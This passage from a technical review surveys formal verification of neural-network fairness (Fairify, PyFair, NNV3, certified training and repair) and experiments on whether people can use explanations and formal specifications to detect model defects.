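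Fairify is much better at finding violations than at ruling them out, so its results do not show that fair networks are rare. A violation in any one box proves that a network is unfair, but a certificate requires every box to be free of violations. Fairify divided the census inputs into 16,000 boxes and, for 11 of the 12 census networks, got through less than 1% of them in half an hour. It could not have certified those networks in that time even if they had been fair.

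Fairify's results are more informative for the small networks where it finished checking every box. One credit network with 24 neurons had violations in 2 of its 201 boxes and certificates for the other 199. Another, with 23 neurons, had violations in 195. Both count as "violation" in the total of 19, though the difference between them would matter to a developer.

Biswas and Rajan also tried the version with tolerances and the version that targets part of the population. On the queries with tolerances, they settled 21 or 22 of the 25 networks within an hour, again without certifying any. The choice of age as the protected attribute is also open to doubt, because a retired client may be more interested in a term deposit than a student is. Somebody has to decide whether a marketing model that uses age treats anyone unfairly.

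### The 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week

Biswas and Rajan print one counterexample in full, from a 71-neuron network trained on census data. Two people who differ only in race get different predictions. Both are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week.

Such people are improbable, and these two may be impossible because their education values may conflict. The census data record education both as a category and as a number. In the counterexample, the number stands for a master's degree, but the category is a bachelor's degree if the categories are numbered alphabetically, as they often are. Fairify only required each attribute to fall between a lower and an upper limit, with no rules about which values can occur together.

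The printed pair is also odd because, in the dataset's usual column order, the value that differs between the two people is sex, not race. Read that way, both are recorded as husbands, though one is female. Perhaps the example came from a different query, or the columns were in another order. Either way, a counterexample is a row of numbers, and someone has to decode it correctly before it can serve as evidence.

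A decision about a person who cannot exist harms nobody, and a single violation is weak evidence of how often the network treats real people differently. Real records are better for measuring that. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, repeatedly sampled people from the datasets and changed the protected attribute at random. For the network that produced the strange counterexample of the 89-year-old, changing race altered the prediction for 1.84% of the people sampled, so that network does have a real defect. The same check found nobody affected for four of the bank networks and the 24-neuron credit network, although Fairify had found violations in all five. Violations in these networks may be confined to people who are rare or do not exist.

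One remedy is to give the solver rules that exclude impossible combinations. Huang and colleagues warn that without such rules, the solver may return people outside the intended population. Some rules are easy to write, such as requiring the two education fields to agree, but others need judgement. A rule that excludes 89-year-olds who work long hours would remove most of the implausible counterexamples, but the guarantee would no longer cover the few real people who fit that description.

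### Newer tools, network sizes and times

Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, starts from a concrete record, notes which neurons are active, and uses a solver to find an input that changes one of those states. It repeats this until the prediction changes or no cases remain. In its simpler form, which starts from up to 1,500 records and varies only the protected attribute, PyFair found violations in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks. These included two that Fairify had left undecided even after the longer run, a 145-neuron network that took 45 minutes and a 40-neuron one that took 28. Together, the two tools have found violations in 24 of the 25 networks. About 17 hours of searching found no violation in the remaining one, a 138-neuron credit network, but nobody has proved that it has none.

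PyFair's full form joins the two copies into one double network, so it can search for both applicants at once. This allowed a test that Fairify's study lacked. Huang and colleagues took five credit networks and set every weight leading from the applicant's age to zero. Anyone could see from the zeros that age no longer affected the output, so the right answer was "fair" in all five cases. PyFair proved this within the 30-minute limit for only two networks. The one with 23 neurons took 1,798 seconds, two seconds under the limit, and the one with 24 neurons took 40 seconds. PyFair ran out of time on the networks with 64, 114 and 138 neurons.

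Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, replaced the SMT solver with a mixed-integer linear program, which represents each neuron's state as a 0-or-1 variable and searches for the pair of applicants whose scores differ most. On the 45-neuron network that the plain solver had settled, the new method found its first violation in 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 139 seconds for Fairify.

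Akash and colleagues also measured how bad a violation is, since a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 gets different decisions just as a pair with scores of 0.02 and 0.98 does. They held a person's ordinary attributes fixed, tried the possible values of the protected ones, and counted how many score bands of width 0.05 the results fell into. In a four-hour search of each census network, they found people whose scores covered at least 16 of the 20 bands. In six networks the scores reached all 20, so the network could give somebody with the same job, education and hours almost any score depending on the protected attributes. Retraining the networks on the violations usually made violations less common but often made the worst spread wider.

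A cheaper kind of certificate covers one person at a time. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a toolbox that computes a set containing every output the network could give for a set of inputs. They tried it on two census networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the protected attribute could change, the toolbox certified 89% of people for the smaller network and 87% for the larger, in under a second each. (Tumlin and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, but it needs no causal model of what else would change with a person's race.)

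When the other attributes could also vary, within the widest tolerance tested, the figures fell to 22% and 27%. The time rose to about 6 seconds per person for the smaller network and 99 seconds for the larger. These percentages count only certificates, so they do not separate people for whom the toolbox proved a violation from those it could not decide.

NNV3 can also analyse much bigger networks if the user accepts a weaker guarantee. For TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in photographs, it checked three properties in about two minutes each by running the network on thousands of samples. The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution give outputs inside the computed set. This is still a mathematical result, but up to one input in a thousand may give an output outside the set, and someone has to choose the distribution. NNV3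 does not yet handle attention layers, which language models depend on.

### Fairness by training and by repair

If large networks are too hard to check after training, a developer could try to build fairness into the training. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) start with a network that Fairify can certify as fair, then train it with a method meant to keep it fair. They used six starting networks, one per dataset, each with 124 hidden neurons. Fairify certified all six, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each.

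This is a smaller advance on the original 25 networks than it seems, because the starting networks have tiny random weights and have learned nothing. The one for the census task is right 75.4% of the time, about as often as a program that answers "under $50,000" for everybody. Its output hardly depends on any of its inputs, so it is easier to prove that it doesn't depend on race.

During training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace some people's protected attributes, with probabilities chosen so that the updates should not favour any group on average. When they changed the protected attribute of each person in the test data, no prediction changed. Accuracy was on average less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary training. They also trained a network with about 8.4 million parameters this way.

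Leaving the protected attribute out of the network's inputs is a much simpler way to satisfy the same formula, and it works for a network of any size without a solver. Proofs of exact individual fairness are therefore useful mainly when the attribute has to stay, as in a medical model that needs a patient's sex, or when someone has bought a finished network and cannot retrain it. Neither the proofs nor leaving out the attribute prevents a lender's network from using postcodes in place of race.

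The buyer of a finished network might prefer to repair it. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) select 100 people from the training data. For each person, they compute bounds on the network's internal activity across every permitted change to that person's attributes. They first train the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. They then use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest adjustment to the last layer that gives each person the same decision under every permitted change.

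Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, an average of 9.2% of the selected people had received decisions that depended on the attribute. After the repair, provably none did. In the full datasets, the share fell from 10.6% to 0.43%, but this improvement was measured rather than proven, so a customer outside the selected 100 may still receive a decision that depends on the attribute. The best of the other repair methods tested left 3% of people in the full datasets affected.

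### Specifications written over concepts

Formulas about loans can refer to the columns of a table, but a photograph has only pixels. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose to write specifications in terms of concepts that people use, for example

$$\text{red}(x) \wedge \text{octagonal}(x) \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}(x), \qquad \neg\,\text{octagonal}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{stop sign}(x).$$

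The network has no output for "red" or "octagonal", so the user adds a detector for each concept. The user trains the detector on the activations of a hidden layer, using a small set of pictures labeled for the concept, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The detector is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it makes the search only slightly harder.

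The detectors give degrees of confidence, which are combined with simple arithmetic. One method that Dankworth and Schwalbe mention is to multiply them, so a sign that is red with confidence 0.9 and octagonal with confidence 0.8 is both with confidence 0.72. A search program can then adjust the pixels little by little to make the whole rule being checked as false as possible. Their position paper argues for using this search to find counterexamples, but failing to find one does not prove that the rule holds.

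The approach is attractive for catching shortcuts because it allows rules such as "if the leaf has no spots, it is not diseased". But in the leaf photographs described earlier, spots and laboratory benches always occur together, so a spot detector trained on them may have learned to detect benches instead. If the classifier also relies on benches, the rule will hold on every picture, and the classifier will pass the check despite using the shortcut.

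The user also has to interpret each counterexample. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that a rule can fail because the classifier misses a stop sign, or because the detector still outputs red after the search has turned the sign grey. The rule itself may also be wrong, since a red octagonal table is not a stop sign.

### Explanations and circuits that come with a proof

A heat map over an image suggests which pixels mattered, but the suggestion may be false. A verified explanation is a set of inputs together with a proof that they were enough to fix the decision. For an image $x$ and a set $A$ of its pixels, the proof establishes that

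$$f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ whenever } \ x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A \ \text{ and } \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for } i \notin A.$$

If the pixels in $A$ stay fixed, the others can change by up to $\epsilon$, in any combination, without changing the answer. The set of all pixels always meets this condition, so the aim is to find a set that would stop meeting it if any pixel were removed.

In a small example using the invented lender, the tolerance is the whole permitted range. For an applicant on £25,000, income alone is a verified explanation, because the lender refuses applicants with that income in both groups. For an applicant on £32,000 in group 1, income alone doesn't explain the refusal, because the lender would approve someone in group 0 with the same income. The explanation has to include the protected attribute, which proves that the attribute mattered for this person.

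The standard procedure for an image goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it runs a verifier to check whether the network's answer could change if that pixel varied along with those already left out of the explanation. If it could, the pixel stays in the explanation. This takes one query per pixel, so a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 queries, or 13 minutes at one second per query. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 queries, or about 14 hours at the same speed. Queries about a network that can classify photographs would take much longer than a second, and might never finish.

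The proof's value depends on $\epsilon$. Suppose the explanation for a diseased leaf contains only pixels on the leaf. If $\epsilon$ permits only slight changes in brightness, the proof shows that the classifier ignores such changes to the bench, but not that it would classify the leaf the same way in a field. With a larger $\epsilon$, the set of pixels usually has to grow until it includes much of the picture. The procedure can also produce different sets if it visits the pixels in a different order, and a correct set may be a scattering of dots that means nothing to the plant pathologist who has to judge it.

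Proofs can also support claims about a network's interior. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour on its own. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off everything else, or replacing it with average activity, and comparing the outputs on a sample of inputs. To turn this into a proof, they can place the full network $f$ and the circuit $g$ side by side, much like the two copies in a fairness check, and have a verifier show that

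$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a stated range.}$$

Fairify's safe pruning does this with $\delta = 0$. In the box that contains the 89-year-olds, it removed 86% of the neurons, and the remaining neurons provably give the same output as the full network for everyone in the box. A different set of neurons may remain for people in their thirties. The proof shows that the remaining neurons are sufficient, but a person still has to work out what they compute and whether that is a reasonable way to predict income. Someone also has to choose the range, the tolerance $\delta$ and the values that replace the removed parts. A circuit that passes when those values are zeros may fail when they are averages.

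### When the proof itself goes wrong

Solvers usually treat a network as a mathematical function of exact numbers. Computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common single-precision format, $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$. Suppose a lender's score contains the term

$$(10^8 + s) - 10^8 - s,$$

where $s$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. In exact arithmetic the term is always zero, and a solver would correctly prove that $s$ has no effect. A computer that works from left to right gets 0 for the second group and −1 for the first, so the certified network takes a point off everyone in the first group. This is unlikely to happen by accident with such large numbers, but a dishonest developer could build it in.

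Smaller discrepancies can arise without any dishonesty. Many networks use a sigmoid function to convert their score to a probability, then approve anyone above 0.5. Fairify instead checks whether the score is above zero, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic. But for a score of one billionth, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 0.5, so the program refuses an applicant whom the proof treats as approved. Huang and colleagues accordingly state that PyFair's certificates apply to the network as the solver represents it and do not automatically extend to the running program.

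NNV3 closes part of this gap by allowing for changes in the stored weights. Tumlin and colleagues took a network with 2,304 hidden neurons that reads handwritten digits, and let the weights of one layer shift by as much as rounding to eight bits could change them. The toolbox proved that 69 of 100 images would still be classified safely, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It does not yet model the rounding that happens during calculation in networks compressed this way.

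A proof may also establish less than its summary suggests. Zhang and Sun state that their training guarantees a fair network, but their theorem proves only that each updated network is "expected to be" fair. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a weight moves up or down by the same amount, the expected change is zero, but the weight always moves. The argument also assumes that steps are small enough for a straight line to approximate the network well. Their test results are strong evidence about the people in the test data, but only the untrained starting networks have a certificate that covers everyone.

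The same paper also makes a simpler mistake. It states that Fairify found violations in 15 boxes for the 145-neuron census network, but Fairify marked those boxes "unsatisfiable", which means it certified them as fair. Since specialists misread a certificate as a violation, a bank's compliance department could too.

Verifiers sometimes give contradictory results. Akash and colleagues report that they certified two of the bank networks as fair, with 318 and 145 neurons, but Fairify and PyFair's simpler search had each found violations in both. The results for the larger network may be compatible, because Akash and colleagues ignore score differences of 0.05 or less, and two people scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get different decisions. That tolerance cannot explain the contradiction for the smaller network. When they ran Fairify on it, it found people whose scores were spread over about five of their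 bands, so the scores must have been well over 0.05 apart. The cause could be an error in the encoding, or a search that ran out of time and was counted as a proof.

In a dispute like this, the counterexample is better evidence than a certificate, because anyone with access to the network can quickly check it by running the network on the two applications and looking at the decisions. Relying on a certificate means trusting the solver, the translation of the network into formulas and the people who wrote both, or repeating the work with a different tool.

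## Experiments in which people inspect explanations and specifications

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to test whether people could tell what was wrong with it. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

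Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers. It got eight right, but misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that Ribeiro and colleagues had invented. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

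LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels. It greys out different combinations of patches, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and looks for a simple formula that predicts the score from the patches that remain visible. Take an invented photograph with three patches: a husky, snow and trees. If the score for "wolf" is 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden, the formula is

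$$g = 0.1 + 0.8\,(\text{snow}) + 0\,(\text{husky}) + 0\,(\text{trees}),$$

where each word stands for 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is not. LIME would therefore highlight the snow. Real classifiers seldom fit such a formula exactly, so LIME chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for an altered copy $z$, and $z'$ lists the patches visible in it. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. LIME also limits the number of patches in the formula so that a person can read it.

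The explanations clearly changed the students' minds, but the experiment made the defect easy to find. The ten photographs included a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky, which is probably why 12 students suspected snow before they saw any explanation. Snow is also easy to see and to name. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. All the students judged the same bad classifier, so we cannot tell how many would also have lost trust in a sound one.

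Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on a defect that nobody had planted. A classifier trained on posts from internet discussion groups distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. LIME's explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this kind of fault.

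They then made a second classifier by removing many of the misleading words from the training data. It scored lower on the discussion posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning read explanations from both classifiers and were good at picking the better one. This is stronger evidence than the wolf experiment because the defect was real and the worse classifier scored higher on the usual accuracy test. The task was still easier than an audit because the workers only had to choose between two classifiers.

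### Heat maps, concepts and training examples

LIME is a form of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Another common form uses gradients. It computes, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and shows the results as a heat map. Neither form can describe a cue that has no particular place in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", a decision that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain.

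Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that measures the importance of concepts instead of pixels. It is called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and runs them all through the network. A simple linear classifier finds the direction $v$ that separates the two sets in the activations of one layer. For each zebra picture $x$, the program then computes

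$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h$ is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. If $S(x)$ is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this happens. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some direction $v$, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores are not consistently above or below one half.

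On two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed that stripes mattered for identifying zebras. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a bias the developers had not intentionally trained for. To find this bias, the user first has to think of the concept "female" and collect pictures of it.

A third kind of explanation ranks the training examples that most influenced an output. A developer could measure the influence of one example by deleting it and training the model again, but doing this for thousands of examples would take too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. If a model has $n$ training examples, removing example $z$ changes its error on a test case $t$ by roughly

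$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is on one example, and the gradient $\nabla L$ measures how that loss changes with each weight. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

Koh and Liang tested this on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The training data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang took a child the model had got wrong and ranked the training patients by their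 influence on that prediction, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The result is impressive, but Koh and Liang started with a child because they already knew that the model's errors involved children.

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of whether people can read heat maps correctly. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, printed captions on some of them, and trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to learn whether it relied on the caption or the picture. TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty crowd workers looked at heat maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.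 The workers did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that the scores would have helped them. The result still counts against heat maps, because the workers knew both possible answers and only had to choose between them.

### Shortcuts that the inspector has not thought of

An engineer who receives a finished model usually has no such list of possible answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in image classifiers. The classifiers estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified a dog's breed.

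They used three cues: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tag was a realistic choice because models trained on real X-rays have learned similar shortcuts. In each contaminated training set, the cue appeared in only one class. For example, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class and on no others.

Contaminated data do not guarantee that a model will use the cue, so Adebayo and colleagues measured whether it did. For a cue $c$ that goes with class $j$, they define

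$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x + c$ is a picture with the cue added. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as defective. Models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as normal. This makes the right answers reliable, but it leaves out models that rely on a cue only moderately, as many real ones may.

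The spurious score is a paired-input test. Anyone who suspects that the tag affects the model's answers can paste it onto some X-rays and count how many answers change, without using an explanation. Explanations would therefore be most useful to someone who does not yet suspect the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with a standard measure of how similar two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover three tasks and four ways of computing a heat map from gradients.

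| Measure | Images compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The defective model's map of a picture with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | The defective and normal models' maps of a picture without the cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | The defective and normal models' maps of a picture with the cue | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
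| False alarm against the ideal map | The normal model's map of a picture with the cue, and the ideal map | 0.41–0.81 | – |

The known-signal measure is the only one for which a high value is good. On that measure, the heat maps did fairly well with the tag but badly with the blur, even though the inputs contained the blur and the researchers knew what to look for. Results for the stripes resembled those for the tag.

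The false alarms are more damaging. With the simplest gradient method on the dog pictures, the defective model's maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map of the tag, and the normal model's maps had 0.76, although that model did not use the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted on such a map could not have told whether the model relied on it.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps give no warning when the inspector has only pictures without the cue. The results for guided backpropagation support this, because its maps for the two models had similarities of 0.64 to 0.75 in the tag experiments. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which the paper counts as weak similarity, so their maps of the two models looked quite different. This difference may not help an engineer, who has no normal model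 for comparison. It is also unclear how similar the maps of two normal models would be.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but did poorly on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores did not distinguish a defective model from a normal one. Adebayo and colleagues also had a program, rather than the user, propose the concepts. The program cuts pictures into segments and treats similar segments as a concept. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

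Training-point ranking had similar limits. For a defective model, a tagged X-ray brought up other tagged X-rays, which is useful if an inspector thinks to start with one. A common check on such rankings is whether the most influential training images are in the same class as the test image. Defective models did better on this check than normal ones because the tag is shared by images of one class, so an inspector could easily take a good result as a sign that the model is sound.

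### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Others saw TCAV scores or influential training examples, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

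| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants who were not warned did not conclusively reject the defective models with any of the methods. Among those who were warned, only the participants who saw TCAV scores rejected them.

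The table shows more benefit from explanations than that summary suggests. Among participants without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the defective model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the control group were significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating of the normal model stayed at 4. So explanations did make people warier of the defective model, though a median of 3 means that at least half of them chose the middle of the scale or higher. Whether that counts as detection depends on what a team does with the ratings. It might find the shortcut if it investigates every middling rating, but it would release the defective model if it releases anything short of a clear rejection.

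A one-point difference may also mean little. Influential examples lowered the rating of the normal model as well, so the people who saw them may just have become more cautious. The control group that received a warning but no explanations still rated the defective model 4 and the normal one 3. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as researchers or practitioners in machine learning, and 52 had no familiarity with it, so the results are weaker evidence about the engineers who would normally do this job.

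### Patterns that a program can find and people cannot

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain plenty of information about a shortcut even if people fail to see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it is defective. The score is this classifier's accuracy on unseen models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the scale is the same for every kind of explanation.

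For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 defective models and 100 normal ones on toy pictures of simple shapes. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the other 30 to test it. All three kinds of explanation scored above 0.5 on both sets of pictures. On one set of three-dimensional shapes, heat maps scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The classifier did nearly as well on pictures from unrelated classes that had no cue, in which the researchers could see no obvious sign of a shortcut.

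This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's explanations, but it is less helpful to an engineer facing an unknown shortcut. The second classifier learned from 140 labelled models, and only someone who knew which cue to plant could have made them. A more useful test would train the classifier on models with square and stripe shortcuts, then try it on models with a different kind of shortcut. The toy pictures are also far simpler than X-rays.

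Cardozo and colleagues also criticized the measures themselves. They made artificial heat maps, some ideal and some pure noise, and scored them with the known-signal measure. The ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so the measure barely separated them. Their own score separated them clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise have a similarity below 0.001, so the two groups evidently did not apply the measure in comparable ways. The criticism shows that the scores depend heavily on how the measure is applied, but not that Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps were close to noise.

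### When people can see the whole model

If a model is so simple that it only multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, the weights fully explain how it reaches its answer, so an inspector does not have to worry that the explanation is false. The inspector does have to worry about this with heat maps and with the reasons a language model writes for its own output.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran randomised experiments in which 3,800 people used models of this kind, which predicted house prices. All the models gave the same predictions, but some participants could see their model's inner workings and others could not. The number of facts that the model used also varied. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

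People who could see the workings of a model that used few facts were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded those who saw it.

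This could happen to a loan officer. Suppose somebody types an applicant's income as £3,000 instead of £30,000, and the model rejects the application. An officer who sees only the rejection may wonder why a person with a good job and no debts was turned down. But if the officer also sees five facts, their weights and the total, they may check the sum, find it correct, and not question the income.

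These experiments are the best evidence here that a faithful explanation is not enough, because they have a control group, a large sample and explanations that are certainly true. However, they measured whether people noticed individual mistakes. Seeing the weights might help more with finding a pattern across many decisions, such as a rule that always penalises one group, because a weight attached to the applicant's sex would be hard to overlook.

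### Reading a formal specification

People also have to check formal specifications. Before a solver can prove that a loan model meets a fairness formula, somebody has to read the formula and agree that it expresses what the bank wants. Papers on formal methods often describe specifications as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen over time, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

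Siu and colleagues tested whether 62 people, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups, could judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team, whose players never move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's movements, and had to say whether every plan that followed the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow it.

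The rules used signal temporal logic, in which $G_{[0,20]}$ means "at every step from 0 to 20" and $F_{[0,20]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 20". An invented rule for a player who starts at home shows why the task is difficult:

$$F_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag}) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home}) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,20]}(\text{away from red}).$$

This mentions the flag, home and red, and a player who fetches the flag and returns satisfies it. But so does a player who walks to the flag and stays there, because that player was at home at step 0. The rule has to require being at home after reaching the flag, for example with

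$$F_{[0,20]}\big(\text{at flag} \wedge F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home})\big)$$

in place of the first two parts.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who approved them all without reading them would have scored about 50%. People were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, an approach that fails on the invented rule.

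Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English translations and some as decision trees. They preferred the English translations but were not significantly more accurate with them. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher overall (a correlation of 0.28). Participants were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

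Other studies suggest that the participants' inexperience and the unfamiliar game do not fully explain this result. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) questioned students of applied logic and 29 researchers who had used a related notation, linear temporal logic, and found similar errors in both groups. Participants had the most trouble translating English into formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of these data and found higher scores than in their own study, but in both, readers were worse at recognising that a sequence of events broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

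In *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning. In the subtitle, they still call the logic tricky "even when showing your work".

### Approving the statement before the proof

The fairness formulas that Biswas and Rajan checked are shorter than most of these rules and do not involve time, so a compliance officer might find them easier to read. But Siu and colleagues' participants had to work out what a formula would permit, which is harder than paraphrasing it. The fairness formula with a tolerance on age is easy to paraphrase, but a reader could do that without noticing that it stops a model from using age at all.

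Familiar words may make this worse. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a formula mentioned real-world things, these experts tended to use everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. People could make the same mistake with a formula about income, age and sex.

A bias towards approval is particularly harmful when a proof comes next. Wrongly rejecting a good specification only loses the bank some time, but if a reviewer wrongly approves a bad one, the solver may prove it, and the bank will have a correct certificate for the wrong property. Suppose 20 out of 100 draft specifications are faulty, and a reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. That leaves 64 sound and 12 faulty specifications, so the share of faulty ones has fallen only from 20% to 16%. If the reviewer is equally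 confident about all of them, confidence ratings will not help to find the 12 faulty ones.

Siu and colleagues caution against applying their figures directly to working systems. Their participants were new to the task, had no experience of how often such specifications were wrong, and risked only a smaller payment. Professional reviewers might do better with practice, and Siu and colleagues think that auditors or lawyers, who are used to looking for ways around a rule, may have skills worth teaching. They also propose asking people to choose the valid specification from several, instead of asking whether a given one is valid. The crowd workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study did well when given that kind of choice, but the benefit may not carry over from lists of words to formulas.

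Another proposal is to show people examples of what a formula allows. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), does this for signal temporal logic. The user writes a formula, inspects its meaning and examples, and revises it if they do not match what the user intended. The researchers used the tool to specify dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Their report is not an experiment, but examples could help with the kind of error that Siu and colleagues observed, because a reader who sees a player standing at the flag until time runs out does not have to imagine that plan.

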